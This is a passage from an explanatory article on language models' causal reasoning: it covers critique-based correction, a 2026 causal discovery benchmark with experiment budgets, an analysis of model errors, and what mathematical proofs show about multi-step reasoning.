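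The comparison also favours the critique because the critique drew on the benchmark's own explanation of the right answer and included the fact that the model had been wrong. On a larger set of scenarios, Chang and Geng compared the causal critique with one of the same length that contained no causal terms. GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9% of its errors with the causal critique and 74.5% with the non-causal one, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo corrected more of its errors with the causal critique (58.7% against 52.8%). Most of GPT-5.2's improvement therefore seems to come from detailed criticism of any kind.

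Chang and Geng want to use such critiques as a training signal, but they haven't trained a language model this way. They tested the critiques on models with fixed weights, and they tested the full learning process only in the simulation. The critiques also apply to the reasoning a model writes out, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

### How the strongest models do in late 2026

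Many published scores on causal tests are for models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The newest model in Chang and Geng's table is GPT-5.2, and the newest that Clarke and colleagues tested is GPT-5.6 Sol. *Causal Discovery Bench*, published in November 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 among its 13 models.

In this benchmark, a model has a limited budget for finding the direct causes of an outcome. It can use the budget on passive records or on experiments, which use more of it and set some variables to chosen values. The variables have random names, so the model can't rely on remembered facts. Changing one variable and leaving the rest alone is not enough to find direct causes. Suppose advertising raises sales only by bringing people to a shop. To discover that this effect is indirect, the model has to change the advertising while holding the number of visits fixed.

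Models differed widely. In one comparison, three models ran controlled experiments without being told to. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right set of direct causes every time, while the other two did so in 60% and 53% of cases. In another, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older but larger model, scored 36%.

The record of each model's experiments also showed that some models reached right answers without good evidence. In a comparison of six models, the two weakest resolved only 2% and 5% of the possible causes through their experiments, but still named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of cases. A test of final answers alone would have credited them with causal discovery.

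Liu and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble designing experiments than interpreting them. When the researchers supplied controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the supplied experiments left the other variables free to change, it found them in only nine, so it often failed to notice that the evidence was unsuitable. The researchers attribute 94.4% of errors in systems with linear effects to experimental design.

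That figure depends heavily on how the researchers counted. Every variable in these systems is visible, so passive records are enough to find the direct causes if one adjusts for the other variables. In about 80% of the cases the researchers could check, the model had already collected enough records to do this but hadn't done the calculation. Counting those records as evidence lowers the share of errors due to missing or inadequate evidence to about 31%. Most of the errors also came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the strongest models.

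A conventional program that made this adjustment found the right causes in 296 of 300 runs. Six language models succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, though most had much larger budgets. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score shows that a language model can do this task, but many current models still do worse than a simple statistical procedure.

Other tests also show that success depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of the cases on ACED's production systems. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in models that work as data analysts. GPT-6 came first in one of its rankings, with a pass rate of 96.1%. In another, GLM 5.3 came first and Astra came fourth.

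### What mathematical discoveries show about causal reasoning

In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and computer programs have checked many of the proofs. A valid proof of a new theorem can't come from memory or from the wording of the question, and a single wrong step can make it fail. These results are strong evidence that AI systems can reason correctly through many steps on unfamiliar problems.

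They are most relevant to computing an answer from a stated causal model. Such an answer follows from the premises, as a theorem follows from its axioms, so a system that can prove difficult theorems can very probably calculate the effect of free shorts from the weather probabilities. It is less certain that the system will do so whenever a question calls for it. GPT-5.2 corrected many of its causal errors only after detailed criticism.

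When a system infers causes from data, its premises are uncertain, and no proof can show which of the causal models that fit the data is true. Mathematical ability helps the system work out which assumptions would settle the question or which experiment would be most informative. But the system can't use mathematics alone to find out whether doctors at a particular hospital gave a drug mainly to patients who were likely to recover anyway. It needs evidence about the hospital, and it has to recognise when that evidence is missing.
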